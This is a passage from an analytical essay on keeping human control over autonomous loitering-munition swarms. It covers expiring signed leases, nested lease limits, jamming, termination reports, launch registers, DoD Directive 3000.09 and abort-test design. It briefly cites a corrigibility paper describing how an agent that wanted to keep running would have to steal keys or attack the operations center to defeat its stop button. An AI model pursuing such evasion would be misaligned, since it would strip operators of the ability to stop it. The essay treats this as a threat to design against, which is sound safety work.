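which means p below about 9 percent. Suppose the example's 30 percent chance of an abort is spread evenly over a 20-minute flight. The chance that the operator has sent one then passes 9 percent after about six minutes of silence. If an attack on a bus costs 1,000 points instead of 50, the limit falls to about 20 seconds. These values are invented, and many commanders would refuse to put a price on a bus. But the calculation does suggest that a permission to attack should have a time limit, and that the limit should be far shorter near civilians.

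### Make permission expire

Holtman's paper on corrigibility briefly describes a way to do this. An operations center run by people periodically sends the agent a new message that permits it to keep using its normal score. The center signs each message with a private key that the agent does not have, and a process in the agent's computing core checks for new messages. If the messages stop coming, the agent treats this as a press of the stop button. People can stop the agent by telling the center to stop sending messages.

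Holtman wanted to make the button hard to disable. An agent that wanted to keep running would have to break the encryption, or attack the center and steal the key, before it could build a fake center. The design also helps a swarm because a jammer cannot block an abort that is signaled by the absence of a message.

Expiring permission also changes what the carrier gains by losing contact. In the receiver example, munitions without receivers were worth one point more to the mission. With expiring permission, those munitions could not renew it and would break off soon after release, so the carrier would lose most of the mission by leaving out the receivers. It would also lose the attack by hiding behind a ridge. A planner scored only on the mission therefore has a reason to keep the link alive. Under utility indifference, no penalty could give it that reason. This works only if the munition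 checks its permission in a part that the carrier's software cannot alter, and if the carrier's score does not compensate it for permissions that run out. With that compensation, the carrier would again be indifferent to losing the link.

Distributed computing has used the same mechanism, called a lease, for decades. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define it as a contract that grants "specified rights over property for a limited period of time." They apply this to files on a central server, which other computers on the network keep as local copies. The server does not let anyone change a file during a lease without the leaseholder's approval. If the leaseholder crashes or loses its connection, the server can make the change without reaching it, once the lease expires.

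An operator can use a lease in the same way. Once the lease has expired, a munition that works as designed has broken off its attack, even if no abort order can reach it. The operator should still send the order, because it can arrive within a second, whereas the lease may have most of its term left.

A renewal can also list the tasks the operator still permits. To protect the bus listed as vehicle 3, the operator leaves it out of the next renewal. A munition that misses both the cancellation and every later renewal will stop attacking vehicle 3 when its old lease expires.

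If the ground station sends the renewals automatically, they show only that the station is working, and the attack would stay authorized even if the operator had collapsed at the controls. Train drivers have to press a pedal or button at intervals for the same reason. A drone system could likewise require the operator to keep a switch pressed or confirm the targets every half minute, though a person who does this for hours may start doing it without looking.

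### Never let a lease outlast the one above it

A chain can stretch a short lease into a long one. Suppose each unit grants its subunits a fresh 30-second lease for as long as its own is valid, and the operator's link fails just after a renewal at noon:

1. The carrier's lease runs until 30 seconds past noon. At the last moment, the carrier renews the leaders' leases for another 30 seconds.
2. The leaders' leases run until 60 seconds past noon. At the last moment, each leader renews its followers' leases.
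3. The followers' leases run until 90 seconds past noon.

A follower three levels down may therefore act for 90 seconds after the operator's last message. At 50 meters per second, it covers 4.5 kilometers in that time. With n levels and a lease of L seconds, the limit is n × L seconds, so each added layer of command can delay the abort by another L seconds.

The remedy is to put the operator's expiry time into every lease. The carrier and the leaders pass on "valid until 30 seconds past noon" unchanged, so every machine stops at the same moment. The follower can then act for 30 seconds and cover 1.5 kilometers, however many levels lie above it. A launching unit may shorten a lease but never extend it. If relays forward the operator's signed message unaltered, even a relay the enemy has captured can't extend the lease. File systems offer a precedent for nested leases. Douceur and Howell use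 "recursive path leases" in a directory service distributed across many machines.

Fresh leases are even more dangerous in a swarm where any unit can renew any other. Two followers that have lost contact with everyone else could keep renewing each other's leases until their batteries ran out. If every lease carries the operator's expiry time, neither follower can renew the other's lease after that time.

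This depends on the clocks, because a munition whose clock runs slow will carry on after its permission has ended. A fast clock only makes it stop early. Gray and Cheriton therefore shorten the usable part of a lease by the delivery time and an allowance for clock error. If a 30-second lease takes two seconds to arrive and the designers allow one second for clock error, the munition has 27 seconds to use.

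Ordinary clock drift is a minor problem. A quartz clock that runs slow by 50 parts per million loses 0.06 seconds in a 20-minute flight, during which the munition flies three meters. Taking the time from satellites is riskier, because an enemy can fake the signal and set the clock back by a minute, which adds three kilometers to the flight. The munitions should set their clocks before takeoff and ignore later corrections unless the operator has signed them.

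Gray and Cheriton point out that a lease can also state a duration, in which case the clocks only have to run at nearly the same speed. A duration suits a file server better than a swarm, because an enemy could record a renewal, block it and replay it later. A munition that counts 30 seconds from receipt would then start its count at the replay.

### How often a lease stops a munition by mistake

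Gray and Cheriton found that with ten-second file leases, the total load on their server was within 5 percent of the load with leases that never expire. But a computer whose file lease runs out just asks for another, while a munition whose lease runs out during an attack may lose the target.

Suppose the operator renews every 5 seconds and each munition misses 30 percent of the renewals, independently of one another. A 30-second lease expires only if the munition misses six in a row. The chance of missing any given six is 0.3⁶, or 0.07 percent, but a 20-minute flight contains 240 renewals, so such a run has many chances to start. Each munition has about an 11 percent chance of stopping by mistake at least once during the flight. With twenty munitions, the chance that at least one stops by mistake is about 91 percent.

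With a 60-second lease, a false stop requires twelve lost renewals in a row, which cuts the chance per munition to about 0.01 percent. But a munition that the abort order does not reach can fly 3 kilometers before it stops, instead of 1.5. Sending renewals twice as often, every 2.5 seconds, lets a 30-second lease survive eleven losses in a row too. This keeps the distance at 1.5 kilometers, with about a 0.02 percent chance of a false stop.

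These figures are for munitions that receive the operator's signal directly. If each renewal crosses three links and each link loses 30 percent of the renewals sent over it, only 34 percent reach a follower.

| Losses | False stop with a 30-second lease | False stop with a 60-second lease |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent, one link | 11% | 0.01% |
| 40 percent, one link, as in the outdoor flights of eight quadcopters | 44% | 0.2% |
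| 30 percent on each of three links | Over 99% | 41% |
| Three blackouts of two minutes each | Certain | Certain |

Repeating each renewal solves the problem in the third row. If every unit sends each renewal three times and the attempts fail independently, 92 percent of renewals reach the followers, and a 30-second lease almost never expires by mistake.

Repetition does not help in the last row, although those blackouts also destroy 30 percent of the renewals in a 20-minute flight. Only a lease of more than two minutes would outlast them, and a munition flies 6 kilometers in two minutes. Designers should therefore base the term on records of how long real outages last, since the average loss rate can be badly misleading. Such records exist. A member of the Typhoon unit told Gosselin-Malo that when a pilot loses control of a drone, the unit examines the frequencies, altitude and route, and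 collects this information over long periods to find patterns.

Lost renewals also cluster across munitions. If the failures are independent, two or three of the twenty munitions stop by mistake on an average flight, and the others can usually finish the mission. If all twenty depend on the same failing transmitter, they lose the same renewals. The chance of any mistaken stop then falls from 91 percent to 11 percent, but when one happens, all twenty munitions stop at once.

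A false stop disrupts the mission less if different activities have leases of different lengths. Flying to the valley and searching it endanger few people, so permission for them can last many minutes. Only the permission to attack has to be short. Ukrainian cargo drones already fly most of their route without an operator's input, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting them. If a munition is allowed to keep searching without contact, it loses little when its permission to attack lapses while it has no target.

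### The case for attacking through jamming

An enemy can use jamming to defeat a swarm that stops when jammed, and many people who build drones for Ukraine want to prevent that. UNITED24 Media's *How international volunteers are building AI mothership drones* presents resistance to jamming as the biggest advantage of AI-guided drones. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry* (2026), the ministry says that within a few months Ukrainian forces quadrupled their destruction of enemy equipment and supply routes far behind the front. It credits AI with helping drones in areas where the enemy often jams or fakes navigation signals.

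The ministry's figures are good evidence that drones should be able to navigate without satellites. Whether a drone should attack without current permission is a separate question, because the same software could fly it to a holding area or home.

A lease also makes an attack harder to stop by jamming, because the enemy has to block every renewal for the full term. A single renewal that gets through starts a new lease. Suppose a jammer on one of the launchers has a range of one kilometer. A munition flying at 50 meters per second crosses that distance in 20 seconds, so it can finish the attack on a 30-second lease if it received a renewal just before entering the jammed area. Gosselin-Malo's interviewee says that each side typically switches on its jammers after noticing a flight, and that shortages of power and people keep the jammers from running all day and night. Munitions that circle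 outside the jammed area can wait for a gap in the jamming.

Better links also help. Carriers that double as relays give their FPV drones a much stronger signal, and some drones carry two or three receivers on separate frequencies. Moroziuk's *'Very difficult to defeat'* (2026) reports that Russia connects long-range attack drones in mesh networks, in which the aircraft relay one another's signals. Other drones trail a fiber-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that these make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But Gosselin-Malo's interviewee puts their success rate at 40 to 50 percent at best, partly because artillery, power lines and other friendly drones cut the cables. Twenty munitions trailing cables over one road might well cut one another's. A cut cable can't be restored in flight, so a drone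 with no second link needs a default for the rest of its flight.

Regular renewals also give the enemy more transmissions to trace. The Hoover Institution note lists ways to make signals harder to detect, including short bursts, low power, directional antennas and frequency hopping. A renewal contains little enough data to send in a short burst, and the munitions can receive it without transmitting.

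In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli addresses the objection that if losing contact restricts what a weapon may do, an enemy will jam continuously to create a sanctuary. Oktenli replies that unrestricted permission does not defeat the jamming either and "simply converts uncertainty into permission." He argues that designers should instead give the weapon something useful to do without permission to attack, such as continuing to track the target, moving to a better position, relaying data or returning. The weapon could still be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree about them.

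These replies only reduce the problem. An enemy with enough power to jam the whole valley for half an hour can protect the column until the munitions have to return. A commander who finds that unacceptable can set a longer lease before launch for targets such as parked bombers, knowing that an abort may have no effect until the lease expires.

### Restore permission slowly

The enemy may also jam in pulses, which Oktenli warns can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. If one clean signal immediately restores everything a weapon was allowed to do, the weapon may alternate between attacking and waiting, at moments the enemy can influence. Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately," which he considers compatible with the US directive on autonomous weapons.

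For the twenty munitions, this could mean losing permission to attack as soon as the lease ends, then holding for a few minutes before flying home. To leave the hold, a munition would need three renewals in a row, which takes about 32 seconds on average if each renewal has an independent 30 percent chance of being lost. Even with a 30-second lease, a munition that received the operator's signal directly would spend about 0.3 percent of its flight suspended by mistake. The 11 percent chance of a false stop therefore does far less harm than it would if every lapse sent the munition home.

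Three renewals show that the link works again, but the road may have changed while the munition was out of contact, so the operator should confirm the target from a current picture before the munition attacks. Renewals must never lift an explicit abort order, because the operator may be sending them only to keep the other munitions searching.

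## Confirm the stop in flight and test it before fielding

After an abort, the operator has to tell a rescue team whether it can drive to the buses. To do that, the operator needs evidence of what all twenty munitions have done.

### One report for the whole chain

The operator can't confirm a stop just by asking each of the 21 machines whether it has stopped, because in a swarm that passes tasks around, an answer can go out of date within a second. A munition that has turned away may receive a new target from a leader that missed the abort order. *Termination Detection*, a set of lecture notes by Fatourou, defines the state the operator is waiting for as one in which no machine has a step left to take and no message is in transit. Both conditions matter because a single attack task in transit can restart a stopped munition.

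Dijkstra and Scholten (1980), in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, solved this problem for work that starts at one machine and spreads from there. They call that machine the gate, and whatever sends it the first message is the environment. In the running example, the carrier is the gate and the operator is the environment. The method requires one report for every task that a machine hands out:

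1. A unit that hands out a task waits for a report on it. Releasing a munition with a stretch of road to search counts as handing out a task.
2. A unit that had no work remembers who gave it some. That machine or person is its parent.
3. If a busy unit receives another task, it acknowledges that task at once, because its parent is already waiting for it.
4. A unit reports to its parent only when it has stopped and is not waiting for any reports itself.

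A follower has no subunits, so it reports to its leader as soon as it has stopped. A leader reports once it has stopped and all four of its followers have reported. The carrier waits for all four leaders to report, then sends the operator one report covering all 21 machines.

This works because every busy unit has a parent that is still waiting for its report. That parent cannot have reported yet, so its own parent is waiting too, and so on up to the operator. While even one munition is attacking, the carrier cannot correctly report that the chain has stopped.

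The method also works when a task arrives late. Suppose the leader of group 2 misses the abort and assigns vehicle 3 to a munition in group 1 that has already stopped and reported. If the munition accepts, it becomes busy again, with the leader of group 2 as its parent. That leader can't report until the munition has finished, so the operator doesn't get a premature all-clear. However, the method only detects the attack. To prevent it, the munition must have a record of the cancellation and reject the task.

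Launching units have to track these reports from the first release, because a unit that starts counting when the abort arrives may no longer have a record of a task it assigned.

### Where the method breaks

The method works only if every machine survives long enough to report, but a loitering munition destroys itself when it completes its task. Suppose one follower in group 4 hit a launcher a minute before the abort, and the leader of group 3 has just crashed. The other 18 munitions all turn away, including the four followers in group 3, which received the operator's direct broadcast. But the leader of group 4 is still waiting for a report from the destroyed follower, and the carrier is waiting for reports from both leaders, so the operator receives no confirmation.

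A missing all-clear is safer than a false one, but if the all-clear is missing after nearly every mission, its absence no longer warns the operator of a problem.

Lost messages have the same effect. If each link delivers 95 percent of messages and every unit sends the order and its report only once, the order and all 21 reports get through in just 12 percent of aborts. If units send everything three times and the attempts are independent, this rises to 99.5 percent, but the extra copies can make a simple count wrong. A leader that counts four reports may have received three copies from one follower and one from another, while the remaining two are still diving. Each report therefore needs the munition's name and a sequence number.

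A false report is more dangerous than a missing one. If a fault or an attacker makes the leader of group 2 falsely report that its group has stopped, the carrier counts it like any other report. The operator then sees an all-clear while five munitions may still be attacking.

Designers can limit this damage by giving every munition its own key to sign its own report. Leaders then forward their followers' reports unchanged, so an enemy who captures a leader can forge only that leader's report. The operator receives 21 reports instead of one, but at a hundred bytes each they total about two kilobytes. Combining reports at every level saves traffic in a network of thousands of computers, but with 21 munitions the operator is better off with the full list.

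A signature proves which munition sent a report, but a faulty munition can sign a false one. Before anyone drives onto the road, the operator should compare the reports with an independent source, such as a scout's camera or a radar.

### Keep a launch register

The operator needs a list of everything the carrier has released to know which reports are missing. The ground station should keep this launch register, with a copy on the carrier, and the software should block the release of any munition that has no entry. Each entry records who released the munition and when, who can stop it now, which tasks it has received, when its lease ends and what it last reported.

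Suppose the operator last renewed the 30-second leases at noon and sent the abort order ten seconds later. This time the group 3 followers cannot hear the direct broadcast. The register might then show:

| Munitions | Entry in the register | What the operator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 14 in groups 1, 2 and 4 | Each has signed a report that it turned away | They have stopped, unless a report is false |
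| 1 follower in group 4 | It announced its final dive a minute before the abort, and a camera showed the hit | It no longer exists |
| 4 followers in group 3 | No report; leases end at 12:00:30 | They break off by a few seconds after 12:00:30, if their leases work |
| Leader of group 3 | No signal since shortly before noon; same lease | It has crashed, or the same deadline applies |

The extra seconds allow for clock errors and for a munition that is too deep in its dive to pull out. With the register, the operator has to worry about five munitions for about half a minute, whereas Dijkstra and Scholten's method alone would have left the operator waiting indefinitely without a report. If another leader is within range of the four followers, it can collect their reports, and the register then lists that leader as their new parent.

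The lease is least certain to work on silent munitions, the ones that need it. A munition may be silent because its computer has frozen, and a frozen computer does not check a lease. Designers can reduce this risk by running the lease timer on a small, separate processor that can steer the munition away by itself.

The battery sets a final limit that doesn't depend on software. The munitions in the running example have 40 minutes' endurance, so none can still be flying 41 minutes after release, although an unexploded warhead may be lying on the road. Drones that can land and wait for a target, like those the Gogol-M carries, have no such limit.

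### A decision that never reached the controls

A munition can correctly report that it has accepted an abort order and still fly into its target if the part that handles messages fails to pass the order to the part that steers. The US Air Force had a failure of this kind in December 2020, in the first flight test of Golden Horde, a program to make guided weapons cooperate in flight.

Space Daily's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021), a reprint of the Air Force's release, describes a test in which an F-16 dropped two Small Diameter Bombs. Each had a radio, a seeker that detects GPS jammers and a processor running the cooperation software. The bombs established contact with each other and detected a jammer. The preloaded rules of engagement ranked two other targets highest, so the bombs selected those. But because of an improper software load, the new guidance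 commands never reached the bombs' navigation systems, and both bombs hit a fail-safe target location instead.

Scott (2021), writing for Janes, says instead that the fault kept the weapons from sending each other targeting updates. The Air Force's account is probably more reliable. The difference matters to testers because a radio check would have revealed the fault Scott describes but not the one the Air Force describes, in which the radios worked.

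If the two bombs had agreed to abort, the same fault would have kept them on their old course while their radios reported agreement. So a correct decision in the network is no evidence that any unit has changed its behavior. A stop report should depend on what the munition is physically doing. For example, the software might send one only when the munition has flown away from the road for several seconds, its navigation system no longer contains a target, and its warhead is safe.

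The later Golden Horde tests went better. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021) reports a successful test with four bombs in February 2021. The laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) reports that two F-16s released six bombs in the final test that May, and that the test met its three objectives.

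The published account of Auterion's demonstration in Maryland reports a successful attack but gives no information about whether the drones could be stopped. The outdoor flights by Phillips and colleagues are more relevant, but they tested whether each drone could stop itself to avoid a collision, not whether an operator's order could stop the whole group.

### The rules for judging a stop

For American weapons, the main standard is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Several of its requirements apply to an abort:

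- A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before it continues.
- The controls must show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.
- If the weapon uses AI, people must be able to disengage or deactivate it when it shows unintended behavior.

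A lease is one way to meet the first requirement, because it sets how long the weapon may attack without further input. But the directive does not require operators to be able to call off every attack. It defines a class of "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, in which a person can end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, but also allows autonomous weapons outside that class. Some "fire and forget" munitions count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in ways that make the seeker likely to find only the chosen targets.

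Under the previous version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost contact was not allowed to select and attack targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 version has no such rule. It mentions degraded communications and jamming only as possible causes of failure, and requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures in general. Like any rule that relies on earlier approval, the old one might not have protected the buses.

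Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the revision for leaving key terms ambiguous and still allowing the department to waive senior reviews of some weapons.

A newer version of the directive may soon replace this one. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline was September 3, but it appears that no new version had been publicly reported by early December. One aim, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), is to ensure that autonomous weapons "respect the chain of command." The memorandum also calls for contracts that prevent vendors from disabling mission-critical systems without federal approval, so a manufacturer could hardly keep an abort key for its own use.

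The 2023 directive does not mention munitions that other machines launch or direct. It applies to a "weapon system," which could mean one munition, the carrier or all 21 machines. A manufacturer could therefore test the carrier and the munitions separately and pass both, even if an abort order cannot get from one to the other. CSIS would treat a whole kill chain, meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, testers would have to judge whether the entire chain stops. A buyer can already require such a test in the contract.

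International talks have not filled the gap. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapons, met in Geneva to consider rules for autonomous weapons. They failed to open treaty negotiations because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). They agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument," whose content and legal status remain unsettled. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

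The convention's expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). So the conference gave testers no agreed international standard for deactivating an autonomous weapon, whether a person or another machine launched it.

### How many trials a 99 percent chance requires

Suppose the buyer wants a 99 percent chance that all 20 munitions stop after an abort order. If failures are independent, each munition can fail to stop no more than about 0.05 percent of the time, because 0.9995²⁰ is about 0.99.

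To show with 95 percent confidence that a munition's failure rate is below 0.05 percent, testers need about 6,000 trials without a failure. A munition with a true failure rate of 0.05 percent would have a 0.9995ⁿ chance of getting through n trials without a failure, which falls to 5 percent at about 6,000 trials. A munition with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass. If testers plan to allow one failure, they need almost 9,500 trials.

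A short series of tests can miss a failure rate that is too high for a swarm. The drones that Phillips and colleagues flew detected all 140 forced collisions. With 95 percent confidence, that result rules out only failure rates above 2.1 percent. If each of 20 munitions failed to stop 2.1 percent of the time, all 20 would stop in only 65 percent of aborts.

Testers can run most of these trials on the ground. They can connect a real munition's receiver and computer to a simulated flight and send an abort order every minute, so 6,000 trials take 100 hours. Each phase of flight needs its own series of trials, because a munition that always turns back in transit may still fail to pull out of a dive.

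#### When the munitions fail together

The calculation assumes that the munitions fail independently. That assumption did not hold in Golden Horde, where both bombs missed their chosen targets for the same reason. A software error, a wrong key or a jammer covering the whole valley could affect all 20 munitions.

Suppose that on 2 percent of missions, the crew loads software that makes all 20 munitions ignore abort orders. Even if the swarm meets the 99 percent target on the other missions, all 20 munitions stop in only 97 percent of aborts overall. Testers who load the software once and run 6,000 trials have a 98 percent chance of never seeing the fault, because every trial uses the same load. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it, they have to prepare the swarm from the beginning about 150 times, following the same procedure a crew would use in the field.

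It is better to test the whole swarm together, because this can also reveal faults that affect several munitions at once. Showing with 95 percent confidence that all 20 munitions will stop at least 99 percent of the time takes about 300 swarm aborts without a failure, which is again about 6,000 munition trials. The 300 aborts should cover different software loads, crews, weather and terrain, because ten aborts on one flight count as only one test of that flight's software load.

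A second way to stop can reduce the number of trials needed if the two fail independently. Suppose a munition fails to obey an abort order 2.2 percent of the time and fails to stop when its lease expires 2.2 percent of the time. Independent failures would occur together about 0.05 percent of the time, and testers would need only about 135 failure-free trials of each. But if one in ten failures of the first kind also causes the second, the munition fails to stop at least 0.22 percent of the time, more than four times the limit. A fault like the one in the Golden Horde bombs would defeat both, because the order and the lease have to reach the same navigation system.

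Failure rates are also a poor guide to deliberate attacks. An enemy who finds a way to block the abort can use it every time, so a design fails if a test team finds one, no matter how many ordinary trials it has passed.

### Test every change of state

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, including an analysis of unexpected emergent behavior. After the software changes, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work. Under the directive, changes to the state transition matrix, a table showing how a system can move from one operating state to another, may require retesting the whole system.

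Such a table helps in planning abort tests. A munition's states might be on the carrier, in transit, searching, diving, holding and returning. An abort from any state in flight should lead to holding, returning or a safe impact point, except in the last seconds of a dive. No stopped state should lead back to an attack without a new order from the operator.

The table covers only one munition, but many failures in a chain occur when two machines are in different states. One leader may still be attacking while another has stopped, or the carrier may receive an abort while a munition is halfway out of the launcher. Testers have to create these situations on purpose because they may be rare in ordinary flights.

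### A checklist for testing the abort

The cheaper tests come first. If one fails, engineers should fix the problem before testers continue.

1. **Software load.** A field crew loads the software and sends an abort to each munition on the ground. The steering commands have to change, because a radio confirmation alone would miss a fault like the one in Golden Horde.
2. **One munition.** Testers abort it in every phase of flight, including near the last point at which it can pull out of a dive. Outside cameras or radar must show it turning away within the promised time and then reaching the recovery area or a safe impact point.
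3. **The whole swarm.** With all links working, the operator aborts the mission. Every munition has to stop, and the launch register must agree with the outside tracking. The carrier and the leaders keep relaying messages until they are no longer needed.
4. **An order during launch.** The operator sends the abort when ten munitions are in the air, one is leaving the carrier and nine are still on board. The carrier must keep the nine. The munition that is just leaving may not have switched on its receiver yet, so the carrier has to repeat the order, and the munition must not attack until it has received a valid lease.
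5. **A cancelled target.** The operator cancels the attack on vehicle 3 while other munitions are free. None of them may take it over, even if a scout reports the vehicle again under a new number.
6. **A sub-mission delegated after the order.** Testers keep the abort from one leader, which then assigns vehicle 3 to a munition that has already stopped. The munition must refuse, and the operator's screen must not show an all-clear while that leader is still active.
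7. **A lost carrier.** Testers switch off the carrier's radios just before the abort, then repeat the test with a leader. Munitions that receive the direct broadcast must stop at once, and the others when their leases expire. The register must list every silent machine as unconfirmed.
8. **Jamming.** Testers block every link for longer than the lease and transmit a false satellite time. No munition may continue its attack beyond the expiry time the operator set, apart from the few seconds allowed for clock errors and late dives.
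9. **A captured relay.** An outside team controls one leader and tries to drop the abort, replay old permissions, extend leases and report that its group has stopped. Every other munition must still stop by the time its lease expires, and the false report must not produce an all-clear.
10. **Repeated swarm aborts.** If the buyer wants the 99 percent figure, testers run about 300 aborts with fresh software loads and different crews, terrain and weather. After any change to the software, the settings or the type of munition, they start again at the first test.
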